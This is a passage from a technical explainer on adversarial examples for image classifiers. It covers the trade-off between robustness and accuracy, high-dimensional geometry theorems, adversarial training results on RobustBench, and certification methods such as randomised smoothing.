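| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the best standard networks often use newer architectures. But the standard accuracies come from published results and collections of trained networks, so the two networks in each pair may differ in other aspects of their training.

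Robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures than they used to. On ImageNet, those published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on such pictures, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ budget reaches 93.6%, about six points below the best standard network, but its accuracy under attack is 75.3%. *VanillaBench* calls the gap universally negative, which is true of comparisons with the best standard network, but a few robust networks outperform the standard network matched to them by at most 0.4 points.

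### The dispute in 2026

Yang and colleagues had already challenged Tsipras and colleagues in 2020 with their measurements of the distances between classes. They blame the conflict between accuracy and robustness on training methods. In some of their experiments, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to two robust training methods, and accuracy on new pictures improved both with and without an attack. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training even improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially of handwritten digits, and began to reduce it only as the training set grew.

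Recent theory supports both sides, under different assumptions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers whose boundaries can be arbitrarily complicated. They compare the classifier with the lowest error under attack to the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label for every input and so has the lowest ordinary error. In any bounded part of the input space, the two differ only near the Bayes classifier's boundary, within a guaranteed distance proportional to the budget ε if that boundary is smooth, or to √ε if it has corners. Cutting the budget to a hundredth cuts this distance to a hundredth for a smooth boundary and to a tenth for one with corners.

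This shows that the conflict fades as the budget shrinks, but not that it is small at a budget of 8/255. The constant in front of ε depends on the data, and for smooth boundaries it also grows with the number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The version for finite data needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension. For a budget of 0.1 in only ten dimensions, it needs on the order of 10¹⁵ samples or more.

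Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier ones about simple classifiers. They cite Nakkiran, who attributes the loss of accuracy to classifiers that are too simple to be both accurate and robust, and they describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as applying to linear classifiers. But the main theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, including the Bayes classifier, so a more flexible network wouldn't avoid the loss. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues hold the data fixed while the budget shrinks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues choose data whose classes are no further apart, on average, than the budget.

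*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves another unavoidable loss of accuracy, for artificial data in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. Except in a special case, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, because the best way to combine features when inputs are attacked differs from the best way when they aren't. Like the example of Tsipras and colleagues, this shows that more data can't always remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, but it doesn't show that photographs resemble the artificial data.

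Researchers who design training methods mostly take the conflict between robustness and accuracy for granted and try to reduce it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several approaches, including training on extra unlabelled pictures and giving more weight to pictures the network gets wrong. *Robust Alignment* (2026) says that adversarial training always reduces accuracy, which is slightly too strong given the exceptions above. It also acknowledges theoretical doubts about whether this loss is inherent, and aims to improve robustness and accuracy together.

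The conflict may also affect some pictures much more than others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a useful feature points towards the correct label with strength η, and an attack can reduce that strength by ε. If η is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, the attack can make the feature point towards the wrong label with strength 0.01. Training on more of these hard examples makes the classifier rely on the feature more, which raises its ordinary accuracy on them and lowers its robust accuracy. If η is greater than ε, the feature still points towards the correct label after the attack, and the two kinds of accuracy rise or fall together.

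## Why inputs can lie close to a class boundary in high dimensions

The chain argument doesn't explain why attacks can change the label of almost any photograph by altering it slightly. Some researchers argue that the cause is geometric, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most members of any large class lie near its boundary, whatever the classifier. Others think that training puts the boundary much closer than it has to be.

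### Almost everything is near the equator

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and everything within 0.05 of it make up 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a hemisphere and everything within 0.05 of it make up at least 98.6% of the surface, according to a bound used in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). A distance of 0.05 is small on this sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.57 apart.

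The squares of the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates, a typical one has a size of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, and it rarely exceeds 0.05. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It applies to every flat cut through the sphere's centre, so a random point is close to nearly all such cuts.

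Class boundaries are rarely this regular, but an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how little boundary a region can have, applies to every shape. If a set fills at least half the sphere, the set and everything within a given distance of it cover at least as much of the sphere as they would if the set were a hemisphere. Suppose a class fills exactly half the sphere. The other half and everything within 0.05 of it cover at least 98.6% of the sphere, so at most 1.4% of the sphere is in the class and farther than 0.05 from its boundary. If the class's members are spread evenly, at least 97% of them are within 0.05 of another class, whatever the shape of the boundary.

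*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar results for balls and cubes. If a classifier divides such a space into a few classes of non-negligible size, most points lie close to a point in another class.

The same geometry applies to a classifier's mistakes. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies artificial data on two concentric spheres and proves an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest mistake. The limit depends on the error rate but not on the classifier. On the 3,072-dimensional sphere, if mistakes cover a thousandth of the surface, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about 0.056. Cutting the mistakes to a millionth of the surface raises this limit only to about 0.086. Several kinds of neural network came close to the limit in the paper's experiments. The paper concludes that,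 for these data, the question to explain is why a network makes any mistakes at all, and that a defence would have to reduce them.

### A theorem about pictures

Pictures with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem there. They take any classifier that labels every point of the cube, and a class whose label covers at most half of it. They write U for the greatest density of the class's pictures compared with an even spread. U is 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube and 2 if they are spread evenly over half of it. If someone draws a picture at random from the class, then with probability at least

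1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier mislabels it or gives a different label to some picture within an ℓ2 distance of ε.

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the isoperimetric inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use gives π. The printed version can fail for a classifier that divides the cube by average brightness. The difference doesn't affect their main argument.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is small, since two random pictures of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart. A change of that size spread evenly over all 3,072 values shifts each by 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps, which people might or might not notice. But the same distance allows a single value to go from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the original and changed pictures are indiscriminable.

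The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ distances. For example, a classifier might label a picture only by whether its first value is above 0.5. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the label only if that value is within 8/255 of 0.5. If pictures are uniformly distributed, 6.3% of them meet this condition, and adding more pixels doesn't change the share. Shafahi and colleagues say the weakness is real and doesn't come from their method of proof.

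The theorem also applies to a perfect classifier, because it is about whether the new label differs from the original picture's class. Whether that difference is a mistake depends on the altered picture's true label.

### Photographs fill very little of the cube

The theorem guarantees little about photographs unless U is small, and a slight restriction on the pictures makes U enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a class's pictures is confined to 99% of the available range, U is about 25 trillion even if the pictures are otherwise spread evenly, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is about 3. If each value is confined to half the range, ε has to be about 26, which is more than the average distance between two random pictures.

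Real photographs are far more restricted than that, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If photographs lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each picture, which thickens the surface, and then looking for adversarial examples close to the noisy copies. U is then finite but still very large, because the layer of noise is thin.

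Shafahi and colleagues also show that more pixels don't necessarily make adversarial examples harder to avoid. Replacing each pixel in an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions but adds no information. It also doubles every ℓ2 distance between pictures, and so doubles the smallest perturbation budget at which adversarial examples become unavoidable. In networks with adversarial training, the budget needed to fool them roughly doubled from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56, and again to 112 × 112. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training.

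Shafahi and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They think this is partly because photographs are more varied than digits, which makes U smaller and the limit on robustness stricter. That is plausible, but photographs are also harder to learn, and nobody knows U for either collection. The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart that some classifier could withstand every perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget on all the collected pictures.

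The theorem must also hold for people, because someone who sorts every possible picture with a fixed list of labels is a classifier. If no change of a given size alters that person's labels for photographs, then photographs can't meet the theorem's conditions at that size. This premise is uncertain because nobody can test every change on a person, but people certainly withstand changes that make ordinary networks fail. Those failures are therefore hard to attribute to a limit that applies to every classifier.

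### Changing a few hundred pixels

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* avoids the density U by counting all possible digital pictures equally. It considers pictures of n × n pixels and any class that contains at most half of them. At most one class can be larger than that. For any number c above zero, fewer than 2e^(−2c²) of the pictures in the smaller class keep their label under every change to cn + 2 pixels. The value of c depends on how many exceptions one will accept. For pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 50,176 pixels in all, the formula gives:

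| Pictures in the class that may resist | c | Pixels changed | Share of all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 0.83 | 188 | 0.4% |
| Fewer than 1% | 1.63 | 366 | 0.7% |
| Fewer than one in a million | 2.69 | 605 | 1.2% |

A classifier that sorts grey pictures by total brightness shows why so few pixels are enough to change a label. It labels a picture "dark" if its pixel values add up to less than 25,088, half the maximum total at this size. In a picture of random noise, high and low values mostly cancel, so the total typically differs from 25,088 by only about 65. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by turning about 65 of the brightest pixels black or about 65 of the darkest pixels white. The paper proves, using this classifier, that its limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

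The same classifier is very robust on many photographs. If a photograph's average brightness is 0.4, its total brightness is about 5,000 below the boundary, so an attacker has to change more than 5,000 pixels. The theorem still holds for this classifier because it covers all possible pictures, and photographs are too small a fraction of them to affect the result.

People may notice a change even if it alters only a few pixels. An altered pixel may go from black to white, and a few hundred such pixels are enough for a line drawing. The paper overlays a drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on random noise, and people can easily see it in both. In the paper's thought experiment, a person labels meaningful pictures and leaves at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled. The theorem implies that, for most of the labelled pictures, some change to a few pixels would make the picture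 meaningless to that person.

A second theorem in the paper measures the change by its ℓ2 distance. For colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a distance of about 6.3 is enough to change the label of more than 99% of the pictures in such a class. Spread evenly, this changes each value by about four brightness steps, which people often don't notice. But turning 13 pixels from black to white produces about the same distance. This theorem comes closer to describing indiscriminable pairs, but it too is mostly about pictures that look like television static.

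### Why random changes miss the boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found that random noise seldom pushes a picture across a class boundary, even when the boundary is very close. They first attacked each picture and recorded the ℓ2 length of the smallest successful change. They then tried 2,000 random changes at each of several larger limits and counted the picture as affected if any of them altered its label. For the first three data sets, they trained a small network on each pair of classes, and the table gives the median for test pictures. GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs, and Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 labels.

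| Data set | Pictures the attack could change | Of those, changed by random noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The chance that a single random change alters the label is usually far lower than these figures, because one success in 2,000 tries is enough to count.

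Concentration of measure explains why random changes to a picture rarely cross a class boundary that a much smaller attack can reach. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a random change typically moves the picture only about 1/55 of the change's length in any chosen direction. A random change ten times as long as the attack therefore typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is a plane at distance ε, a random change of length up to δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 with δ = 10ε, this bound is about one in ten million.

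At that rate, 2,000 tries would change the label of only about 0.02% of the pictures, but in the experiment they changed 40.6%. A flat boundary at the distance found by the attack therefore doesn't explain this result. The boundary may bend around some of the pictures, or the attack may have missed a closer point on it. If the boundary were half as far away, a random change would cross it about once in several hundred tries, so 2,000 tries would nearly always change the label.

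Sutton and colleagues also describe a simple model in which accuracy, vulnerability to attack and resistance to noise occur together. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are a short distance apart, for example 0.1. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Suppose the points are spread evenly through each ball. In three dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely and the classifier labels only about 54% of the points correctly. In 10,000 dimensions, it mislabels fewer than two in a million, because a point's position along the line between the centres typically varies by only about 0.01, while the boundary is 0.05 from each centre.

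For the same reason, nearly every point is within 0.1 of the boundary. An attacker can change its label with a step of that length, although two members of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. A random change, even one of length 0.5, alters the label at most 0.4% of the time. The same attack works on almost the whole class, because every point has to move in the same direction. The attacker can find that direction easily, since the gradient of the loss points along it.

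The model explains how a boundary can be close to every input and still hard to hit by chance, but it doesn't explain mistakes. Moving a point in the left-hand ball by 0.1 towards the right-hand ball puts it inside the right-hand ball, where it is as typical of that class as any other point, so its new label is correct. In contrast, a photograph of a cat with a little calculated noise added is not a typical photograph of a dog, so the label "dog" is wrong.

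### How much of the space a label fills

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is the cause, but they mean the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class. They define this region as all the inputs to which the network gives that class's label with more than 90% confidence. To sample the region for "cat", for example, they start from a picture of random noise and adjust it until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. They repeat this with up to a million noise pictures.

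Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, takes the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. Three equal variances give 3, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, and a single nonzero variance gives 1. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It is too low in high dimensions unless there are enormously many samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

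The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an undefended network, and about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions, the ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a meaningless string of letters.

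Salvatore and colleagues infer that people and networks are "exponentially misaligned", since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. But their comparison is uneven, because for networks they sample everything that receives a label, including noise, whereas for people they use only existing photographs. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with any of countless patterns of faint noise added. The set of all pictures that people would confidently call cats must therefore be much larger than the set of cat photographs.

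A participation ratio of 250 means that the samples vary mainly in a few hundred directions. The region where the network's confidence is above 90% still extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, for robust and fragile networks alike. This is because, if a network's confidence varies continuously and is above 90% for some picture, it stays above 90% for every sufficiently similar picture.

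The starting pictures also affect the result. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the undefended network's samples. This is probably because the network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, so its samples are still nearly pure noise. That is itself a failure of the network, but it also means that the ratio partly measures how easily the network can be fooled.

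### What the correlation can show

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions by both methods. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. Their regions were also farther from random noise, with a squared ℓ2 distance of up to about 600, compared with nearly zero for the most fragile networks. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. Salvatore and colleagues found similar trends on ImageNet.

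A toy model supports a causal explanation. In it, the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. A random point's squared distance from the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus more if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d = D. But even the latter is a distance of about 7, which is roughly a third of the distance between two random pictures and four times the longest change that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. So the model predicts that larger regions will be closer, but it doesn't explain why a real network's boundary is as close as it is.

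The correlation has several possible explanations. A smaller region may make a network more robust, as Salvatore and colleagues propose, or adversarial training may cause both by making a network ignore noise. Part of the correlation probably comes from the method, because a robust network requires larger changes to the starting noise, which move the samples further from pure noise. The fixed 90% confidence threshold adds to this because it selects a much more extreme set of inputs for robust networks. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% confidence on test pictures, but robust ones typically reach only 60% to 70% on pictures they label correctly.

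A better test would be to shrink the regions directly, without training on attacked pictures, and see whether robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink them. Still, the samples suggest that the measurement captures something about perception. For one network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples looked like those animals. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples looked like noise.

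### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already questioned explanations based on dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that in a linear classifier with many inputs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the change need not be any larger relative to the score. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 change needed to fool them on 99% of the digits was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, roughly in proportion to image width. The altered digits looked much the same at either size.

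They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. The smallest change that flips its answer shifts the right half past grey towards the other colour, which would change a person's answer too.

One explanation is that a boundary can separate the classes well and still be tilted so that it lies close to them. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is near 1 for cats and near −1 for dogs. The second stays close to 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of the first number has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical cat. Another classifier adds 100 times the second number to the first before checking the sign. It gives practically all real inputs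 the same labels, because 100 times the second number is usually only about 0.1. But changing the second number from 0 to just below −0.01 changes a typical cat's label to dog. The second classifier's boundary is about a hundred times closer, and a test on ordinary inputs would hardly reveal the difference.

In an example from Tanay and Griffin, the data vary a thousand times as much in one direction as in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° brings it about six times closer to the centre of each class but changes only 0.2% of the labels. They found that a linear classifier's boundary tilts this way when the classifier fits accidental details of the training data. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, reduces the tilt.

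Photographs vary little in many directions, which gives a class boundary many ways to tilt. Salvatore and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 pictures have a variance of less than a millionth in some directions. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so many of those directions are probably fine-grained patterns, and Tanay and Griffin observe that the perturbations that fool deep networks are mostly fine-grained. But their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so it shows that tilting could explain why a deep network's boundary lies close to photographs without establishing that it does.

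Interference between features could have a similar effect. Suppose a network represents 1,000 features, such as "wheel" or "fur", in a layer of 100 numbers. It can't give each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the directions overlap. If the directions are random, two of them typically overlap by about 0.1, so a full-strength "fur" raises or lowers the reading for "wheel" by about 0.1. With ten features present, these errors partly cancel and total about 0.3, which is often tolerable.

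An attacker can make the errors add up instead. The smallest change that raises the reading for "wheel" by 1 raises the wheel feature by only about 0.09 and shifts each of the other 999 features by about 0.009 in whichever direction increases the reading. Its ℓ2 length is 0.30, compared with 1 if the features didn't overlap. A random change of the same length would typically alter the reading by only 0.03. This calculation reproduces the gap between random and adversarial changes even though nothing forces the boundary to be close, since a layer with 1,000 numbers could keep all the features apart. It doesn't show how much of real image classifiers' vulnerability comes from interference.

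Salvatore and colleagues discuss another explanation, which they attribute to Ilyas and colleagues, that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. They object that this wouldn't explain why the whole region for a class becomes more compact in robust networks. The objection isn't decisive, because a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns would also stop classifying most random noise as cats. Its samples would then need larger and more structured changes, which would lower the participation ratio.

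## What training, certification and abstention can achieve

A remedy for adversarial Doppelgängers can remove them, move them to inputs that matter less, or mark the inputs where they occur. If a problem is not well defined, no classifier that uses every label can be free of them, and Kamberov points out that robust training can't change this. Moving them can still help a lot. In the film that turns a cat into a dog, a label change between two middle frames does little harm, but one right next to a clear photograph of the cat is a serious fault.

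### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked each training picture with a single large step. Most later methods use several small ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε of the picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If any value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
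4. Repeat the second and third steps, for example ten times.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the attacked picture, using the original picture's label.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. A single-step attack requires less, but the network may learn to resist only that attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports one comparison on CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, in which robust accuracy was 0% after single-step training and 4.13% after ten-step training.

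RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table combines RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 result under the usual ℓ∞ budget with the top AutoAttack results from *VanillaBench* for other data sets and budgets. Wang et al. (2024) trained the network in the last row on web images as well as ImageNet (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations in its internal features.

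| Data set and budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, probably 4/255 | Wang et al. | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The budget in the last row is inferred from Wang et al.'s report that they beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. That puts the previous record at about 59.6%, which matches the best result at 4/255 at the time.

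On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 44.04% for a network published in 2018 to 65.87% in 2020 and 73.71% in 2024. Much of the later progress came with more data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their network still ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first in June. But the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting their networks. The remaining errors include pictures that people misread after the attack, so 100% is not a realistic target.

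These figures are upper limits, and some have already been lowered. MeanSparse seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the network from Bartoldson and colleagues from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a different attack reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. MeanSparse's suppression step leaves AutoAttack without a useful gradient in places, so the researchers used an attack that replaces that step with a smooth approximation. A second MeanSparse network on the CIFAR-10 list fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, so the other MeanSparse figures in the table may also be too high. Four defences near the bottom of the list have robust accuracies below 2%. Bastounis and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint that defences published at leading conferences have been surprisingly easy to overcome.

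Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. For a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

None of these results measures adversarial Doppelgängers directly. A picture counts as vulnerable even if people can see every change that fools the classifier, and it counts as safe even if it has a Doppelgänger with a different label outside the norm ball. Adversarial training probably removes many adversarial Doppelgängers that differ from photographs by one or two brightness steps, which people mostly miss. But the boundary then lies elsewhere, and any chains that cross it there contain adversarial Doppelgängers.

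### Moving a boundary towards the right place

In a well-defined problem, training can in principle move the boundary to where no chain crosses it. Kamberov gives the example of classifying numbers as positive or negative, where the true label changes at 0 but the classifier's boundary is at a positive number ε. Moving the boundary towards 0 always improves accuracy, but it can at first increase the number of mislabelled adversarial Doppelgängers. The point at which that number starts to fall depends on the bell curve he uses, which has mean 0 and variance 1/2.

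Suppose each round of training takes a correctly labelled number just above ε, finds a Doppelgänger just above ε/w that the classifier classifies as negative, and trains the classifier to classify it as positive. One round can move the boundary from ε to ε/w at best, so repeated rounds can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to 0 but never to 0 itself. With w = 1.1, a classifier that starts at ε = 1 needs at least 43 rounds to exceed 99% accuracy.

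The probability of a mistake is erf(ε)/2, so accuracy is 1 − erf(ε)/2 and always rises as ε falls. The mislabelled numbers that have correctly labelled Doppelgängers lie between ε/w and ε. Their probability is

M(ε) = ½ [erf(ε) − erf(ε/w)].

The derivative of erf(x) is (2/√π)e^(−x²), which gives

M′(ε) = (1/√π) [e^(−ε²) − (1/w)e^(−ε²/w²)].

This is zero when e^(−ε²(1 − 1/w²)) = 1/w. Taking logarithms puts the peak at

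ε = √(ln w / (1 − 1/w²)),

or about 0.74 for w = 1.1.

| Boundary ε | Accuracy | Mislabelled adversarial Doppelgängers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.74 | 64.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 74.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.4% | 0.5% |

As the boundary moves towards 0, the interval from ε/w to ε narrows, but it also moves into a part of the scale where inputs are more common. This shift has the larger effect until the boundary reaches 0.74, after which the narrowing does.

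Kamberov's graph leaves out the correctly labelled members of these pairs, which lie between ε and wε. Including them moves the peak only slightly, to √(2 ln w / (w² − 1/w²)), or about 0.70.

In this example, the conflict affects only poor classifiers. The table's last column peaks at an accuracy below 66%, however fine or coarse the viewer's discrimination is, and guessing already gives 50%. If the classifier starts out reasonably good, every round improves it on both counts.

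The example assumes that the training can find Doppelgängers. Ordinary adversarial training uses a fixed distance instead. With a distance of 0.1, it would train the classifier to give points near 0, such as 0.05 and −0.02, the same label, although their true labels differ and this viewer can tell them apart.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a particular input, so no attack within that distance can change the label. RobustBench includes one certified network for CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255. Its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

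One way to certify a network is to limit how fast its scores can change. Bastounis and colleagues explain that a network's sensitivity is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, multiplied by a factor for the nonlinear steps. The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch an input. Suppose three layers can stretch their inputs by factors of up to 2, 3 and 1.5, and the nonlinear steps don't stretch anything. The scores then change at most nine times as much as the input. If the same bound holds for the gap between two scores, and "cat" leads by 0.9, no input change of ℓ2 length below 0.1 can close the gap.

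The bound may be far too loose, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Developers can make it more useful by keeping the norms small during training. Bastounis and colleagues warn that in some problems small norms must reduce accuracy.

Randomised smoothing avoids these calculations by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the network labels a share p of the copies "cat", and p is above one half. If an attacker shifts the picture by an ℓ2 distance δ, all the noisy copies shift by δ too. The share labelled "cat" falls most if the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, in which case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share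 of the standard bell curve below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share stays above one half while δ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. In practice p has to be estimated, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62.

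A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by fewer than three brightness steps. The radius must be 1.74 to cover every change within the usual ℓ∞ budget. If p stays at 0.99, this requires a σ of about 0.75, or three quarters of the range from black to white, but few networks could recognise anything through that much noise.

The smoothed classifier has its own boundary, where the most common label changes and the certified radius shrinks to zero. So smoothing moves adversarial Doppelgängers without removing them, though a small radius can serve as a warning that the label is unreliable.

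### What a norm ball leaves out

Kamberov argues that a certified ball may contain very little of an input's neighbourhood. In the example of lights from 100 to 200 with a cut at 150, the largest possible certified radius for a light of 145 is 5. That ball, from 140 to 150, covers 36% of the light's neighbourhood, which runs from 131.8 to 159.5. For a light of 149, the largest radius is 1 and the ball covers 7%.

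In many dimensions, the certified ball can contain a far smaller share of a picture's Doppelgängers. If they filled a ball with twice the certified radius in 3,072 dimensions, the certified ball would contain about one part in 10⁹²⁴ of them. But this share can be misleading, because the classifier may also give the same label to all the Doppelgängers outside the certified ball.

Increasing the certified radius isn't a practical solution for image metamers. The two fine striped patterns that look like the same grey from a distance differ as much in pixel values as a black picture and a white one. A certificate that covered both would also cover an enormous number of pictures that look nothing like them.

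Kamberov concludes that known certification methods cannot prevent significant vulnerability to adversarial Doppelgängers. His argument supports only the weaker claim that a norm certificate doesn't guarantee protection against them. Measuring how vulnerable a certified image classifier is would require tests with people.

### Training against perceptual distances

Adversarial training can use a learned perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, instead of a norm. The attack searches for the picture with the highest loss among those within a set LPIPS distance of the original. There is no simple rule for bringing a picture back within that limit, so the search usually includes a penalty that grows with the distance beyond it. The network then trains on the resulting picture with the original label. This attack can use slight shifts or changes of colour that a small ℓ∞ budget rules out.

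How much this helps with Doppelgängers depends on the distance measure. LPIPS doesn't reliably match people's thresholds, and like any measure calculated from two files, it doesn't depend on where the viewer is standing. For example, a distance that compares only the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels finds no difference between the rows (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0), because both have the averages (0.5, 0.5). Someone across the room wouldn't see a difference either, but someone close to the screen would. A distance calculated by a neural network also has its own adversarial examples, so the search may find pictures that look clearly different from the original but get a small distance.

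Kamberov says that robust training needs a way to find Doppelgängers and that he knows of no current method that has one. That includes methods guided by salience, which is how strongly parts of a picture attract attention. He says these methods were developed for higher-level tasks, whereas people often tell things apart before attention comes into play.

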